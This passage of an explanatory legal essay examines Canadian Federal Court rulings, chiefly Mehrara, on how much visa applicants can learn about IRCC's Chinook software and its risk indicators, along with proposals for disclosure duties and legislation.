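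The difference between these approaches matters little to applicants whose evidence an officer has plainly ignored, because they can win on the reasons alone, as Khosravi did. It matters more to applicants whose refusal looks adequate on paper but who suspect that a flag or an incomplete display influenced the officer. Under Justice Brown's reasoning in *Haghshenas*, their suspicion is irrelevant. Under *Raja* they may try to prove it, but IRCC holds most of the evidence. Justice Brown said that an applicant who wants to see the full working file, "electronic or otherwise", must ask for it. If the applicant asks after a refusal, the officer may already have deleted the Chinook part.

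One Law360 Canada article still calls *Haghshenas* the leading authority and says the Chinook cases permit automation so long as a human officer remains responsible for the decision. Another, *Decisions made by AI*, reports that attempts to argue that officials must hand over the information that went into the software have so far failed, but predicts that a lawyer will eventually obtain such data. Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers tried to obtain Chinook's data, so the court had a live dispute about the record, which it did not have in *Ocran*.

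## What applicants may learn about the tool: Mehrara and Daly's reading of it

Fatemah Mehrara won her case in October 2024 without seeing any of the Chinook data. The Federal Court (2024) set aside the refusals of her study permit and her accompanying son's visa because the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence. Justice Battista rejected every argument her lawyers made about Chinook.

The officer doubted that Mehrara would go home because her study plan supposedly lacked logic and because having immediate family with her in Canada would weaken her ties to Iran. But only her son was going with her. Her spouse was staying in Iran, and the officer did not explain why the son's trip outweighed that. Justice Battista quoted an earlier ruling that, under such reasoning, officers would in effect refuse everyone who brings a family member.

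Anyone could spot both faults by comparing the application with the reasons. The judge therefore saw no need for further records to decide the case, which weakened the arguments about Chinook.

### Why the Chinook arguments failed

The applicants' expert witness was Will Tao, the immigration lawyer who later co-founded the AI monitoring group. His affidavit was 1,105 pages long, and all but 59 of those pages were exhibits. The minister asked the court to strike it out. Justice Battista admitted it as background on the technology, but gave no weight to the parts that were legal argument.

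The applicants first argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning that the tool had dictated a decision the law left to her. They pointed out that she had not produced Chinook's user manuals and that her affidavit resembled another officer's. They also calculated that she could have had little time for the file. The judge called all this speculative. The missing manuals did not show that she was unable to decide independently, and a government lawyer might have supplied the shared wording. The time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the minister disputed.

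A better-prepared case could improve on the time estimate. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application. A lawyer could put such figures in evidence and cross-examine the officer about them, but an average would not show how long a particular officer had spent on a particular file.

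The applicants also asked the court to drop the presumption that the officer had considered all the evidence in every case involving Chinook. They argued that officers are less likely to view everything in an application when a tool organises and summarises it. Justice Battista kept the presumption, because without it officers would have to analyse every piece of evidence in their reasons. He added that applicants can rebut the presumption without access to the officer's whole file. If the reasons don't mention an important piece of evidence, the court can infer that the officer overlooked it.

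In his master's thesis, *Fair Process*, Tao (2025) objects that the judge did not consider how the technology reduces what officers look at, though he concedes that Mehrara's lawyers did not make this a core argument. The judge's answer works well for a detailed study plan like Mehrara's, but less well for an application whose strength comes from many small documents, none of which an officer would have to mention.

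The applicants' remaining argument, about the certified tribunal record, was that the court could not do its job without the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet the officer had used. Justice Battista replied that they should have brought a motion under Rule 17 of the court's immigration rules, which requires the decision-maker to produce all relevant documents it holds. They had thought a motion pointless because IRCC does not keep the material. He decided the question anyway, as if they had brought the motion.

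Relevance depends on the "real essence" of the case as the applicant pleads it. Mehrara first challenged the reasons, and her lawyers initially raised Chinook only as a "preliminary issue". The judge therefore held that the court needed only her evidence and the reasons.

He also had a reason for excluding each type of record. Working notes, he reasoned, capture passing thoughts that the final reasons replace, and judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine an officer's thinking at every stage. Apart from those notes, the spreadsheet only gathers information that is also in GCMS. The applicants alleged that it also generated statistics, but Tao acknowledged in his affidavit that he did not know whether officers still saw historical trends in Chinook by November 2023.

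### Risk indicators and the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool

Justice Battista took the argument about risk indicators more seriously. Some of these indicators can originate in the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, IRCC's software for finding fraud patterns. Drawing on Tao's affidavit, he explained that the tool scans incoming applications for these patterns and sends a summary to a risk assessment unit. An officer there decides whether to investigate, for example by checking a document with its issuer.

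IRCC maintains in *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system* that the deciding officer sees only the result of that check, which could have taken place without the tool. It adds that Statistics Canada independently reviewed the tool's design.

But IRCC can also adopt a pattern as a risk indicator in Chinook, where it could affect many applications. The judge agreed that bias or improper considerations could enter this way if the tool produced problematic categories. However, the applicants' own evidence described a firewall and an anti-bias process between the tool and the indicators. Mehrara's file also had no flag, which is good evidence that no indicator affected the decision. The officer's testimony that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were helps the minister too, although it is odd that a Chinook user would not know this.

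Justice Battista ended by warning that the record, though complete in this case, might not be in others, "particularly in applications where risk indicators are present". For that reason, he said, IRCC's daily deletion of everything the tool generates "may not reflect best practice". This was not an order. But he had also said that if a motion for production produces nothing, the court should address the missing information when it decides whether the refusal was justified. IRCC could therefore lose a case because it had deleted the evidence of what its officer saw.

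### Daly's two conditions

Daly says that after *Mehrara*, an applicant is entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision. He reads the judgment as requiring the decision-maker to give the court further details only if two conditions are met. The reasons must indicate on their face that the officer used AI or a simpler form of automation, and that the officer used it in a way that casts doubt on the decision's reasonableness or fairness. Daly knew of no Canadian case that had met both conditions.

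Daly finds this consistent with deliberative secrecy, the rule that courts do not look into how a decision-maker deliberated unless there is reason to suspect something unlawful. Justice Battista relied on relevance, so the comparison is Daly's own. It suits working notes, which record an officer's thoughts, but it suits risk indicators less well because they are information that IRCC gives the officer. Deliberative secrecy is also a reason to withhold notes from a court but not to destroy them.

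*Haghshenas* arguably meets the first condition, because the judge accepted that software had assembled the officer's input. It fails the second, because nothing in the officer's notes on the business plan suggested that Chinook had caused an error. *Mehrara* clearly meets the first condition, since the notes mention Chinook 3+, but it also fails the second. Although the reasons were unreasonable, nothing connected their faults to the tool. Even so, Daly's reading is more generous to applicants than *Haghshenas*, in which the judge treated the use of AI as irrelevant.

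In a hypothetical case, an officer refuses a student in two sentences about weak finances, and the GCMS field that would normally read "N/A" contains a warning about the bank that issued her statements. The notes show that Chinook displayed a flag, and she can argue that the officer distrusted her documents for a reason she had no chance to answer. She has a good claim to know what the flag meant and where it came from.

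She could still fail if a court applied Daly's wording strictly, because the two sentences of reasons do not mention the flag. Justice Battista's wording is the better guide. He referred to applications where indicators "are present", and he checked the GCMS field himself. She would be wise to plead the flag from the start, so that the records are relevant to her case. IRCC might resist disclosing them, since it already withholds keywords from the public.

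### The applicant's problem

Such cases aside, under Daly's conditions an applicant whose refusal looks sound has no evidence that the tool influenced it and cannot obtain the records that might supply some. Karas (2026) likewise argues in *AI and accountability* that applicants have to show how technology affected the decision but often cannot get the information they would need.

Lawyers told New Canadian Media that applicants can see little of how IRCC sorts their files. Yameena Ansari said that there is no formal way to challenge the sorting, and no simple notation in the accessible records of whether it was automated. Moayyed has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. That could mean that IRCC rarely flags applications, or that flags influence officers without appearing in their notes. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation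 in Decision-Making* (2024) states that any indicator on an application would appear in the GCMS notes, but also that the department does not track the use of indicators globally. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which explanation is right.

The court answers that applicants can succeed on the reasons alone, as Mehrara did. IRCC answers that a trained officer makes every refusal after a full review and gives written reasons. Neither answer helps an applicant whose officer relied on a flag and then wrote plausible reasons about something else.

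Justice Battista was more demanding in *Ali*, another 2024 case, which Tao discusses. A tribunal had taken away a man's refugee protection after comparing photographs of him with those of a Kenyan student. The man asked how the government had found and compared the photographs. Its lawyer said it had done so manually, without facial recognition software, and the tribunal accepted this. Justice Battista held that the tribunal had acted unfairly, because someone facing the loss of refugee protection is entitled to know the source and method behind the evidence against him.

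Ali had not shown that anyone used software, so he would have failed Daly's first condition. But he stood to lose much more than a visa applicant does, and the photographs were openly part of the case against him. How much the government must disclose therefore also depends on the stakes. Tao doubts that refugees and visitors should be treated so differently, since some visitors go on to claim asylum.

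### Daly's advice and what has happened since

Daly concluded from *Mehrara* that judicial review is not the best way to find out how government uses technology. He suggested that critics put their effort into access-to-information requests and statutory reform.

Most of the reliable information about Chinook has come out through litigation, first in the *Ocran* affidavit and later in the cross-examination of the officer in *Mehrara*. But applicants can't depend on the courts for this information, because the government volunteered the *Ocran* affidavit.

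Tao told Mach that he and Moayyed have also been filing information requests. In his thesis, Tao warns that the results are often late, outdated and heavily redacted, and gives *Mehrara* as an example. Delay especially hurts applicants, who have only 60 days to go to court over a decision made abroad, or 15 days for one made in Canada. Requests are better suited to researchers who want to know how a system works in general, and Daly was writing about advocacy rather than how to win a single case.

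IRCC has voluntarily published little about Chinook. After a parliamentary committee recommended more oversight, IRCC promised an algorithmic impact assessment of the tool by fall 2023. In mid-2026, its table of technologies still listed the assessment as "In progress". IRCC does not consider such assessments mandatory for tools that neither make nor recommend decisions. Yet it claims in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) to conduct them "for all automated systems that support officer decision-making", whether or not they use AI. That claim is premature unless Chinook does not count as such a system.

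The department's first AI strategy, from February 2026, contains more about AI than about Chinook. IRCC divides its uses of AI into everyday administrative tasks, programs that inform decision-makers, and experiments. Its tools may recommend options to officers, but may not refuse an application or recommend refusal. Bellissimo welcomes these categories as an implicit admission that some tools influence how officers reach decisions. He places the routing of applications among the programs that inform decision-makers, but IRCC's summary table lists "triaging applications" and "creating summaries" as low-risk everyday tasks outside the decision-making process. These are among the steps that worry lawyers most, because they affect what an officer sees and in what order.

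Daly and the critics largely agree on legislation. Tao recommends writing procedural protections into the immigration statute. He contrasts visa cases with prison cases, where courts could enforce disclosure and accuracy duties that Parliament had already put in the corrections statute. Bellissimo wants legal standards for automated decision-support systems, and independent audits with public findings.

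Daly and Bellissimo also sat on a 2025 Ontario Bar Association panel with a judge, a Justice Department lawyer and an IRCC policy director. Mangat (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice* that the panel's shared message was that the legal framework was "growing but incomplete". This is weak evidence of Daly's own position because Mangat attributes the message only to the panel as a whole.

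Daly's post does not specify what a new law should contain. One candidate is a duty of candour, which in the United Kingdom requires public bodies to disclose relevant material to the court. Tao cites Daly's observation that Canadian judicial review has no such duty. He also suggests that the prospect of disclosure may have contributed to the British government's 2020 decision to abandon a visa algorithm that the campaign group Foxglove had challenged as discriminatory. Canada has not adopted the idea for immigration, and in February 2026 Bellissimo wrote that the country still had no dedicated legislation on AI and automation in immigration decisions.

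More applicants than ever are going to court. The Canadian Press reports that immigration cases in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, or over 630 for each of the court's 44 judges. In a later Canadian Press story, from August 2026, Chief Justice Alan Diner blames the increase for unmanageable workloads. This gives Daly's advice some practical support, because an overloaded court is unlikely to welcome long disputes about spreadsheets. But an information request cannot overturn a refusal, so applicants will keep suing whatever critics do.

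Some immigration lawyers partly blame automation for the surge. Jacqueline Bonisteel told The Canadian Press that officers now spend less time on each file and that almost every refusal contains the same "canned lines". IRCC replied that it has received more applications than it has places for and has made record numbers of decisions. The filing figures alone don't show whether automation is partly to blame, since more refusals would lead to more lawsuits even if the quality of the refusals stayed the same. The number of lawsuits in 2020 was also in line with the previous decade, although IRCC had introduced Chinook in 2018. A better measure would be the share of refusals that applicants challenge successfully, including those the government agrees to reconsider.

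No known ruling since *Mehrara* has ordered IRCC to disclose Chinook records. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey of the main Chinook cases ends with *Mehrara* and mentions no such order. In the later cases of *Dhaliwal* and *Juarez Lopez*, the judges upheld the refusals without requiring Chinook data. The best test case would be one of the few files in which Moayyed has seen risk-indicator language. Even a strong case might not produce a ruling because, as Tao notes, the government can offer to reopen an application before the hearing, and most applicants accept.
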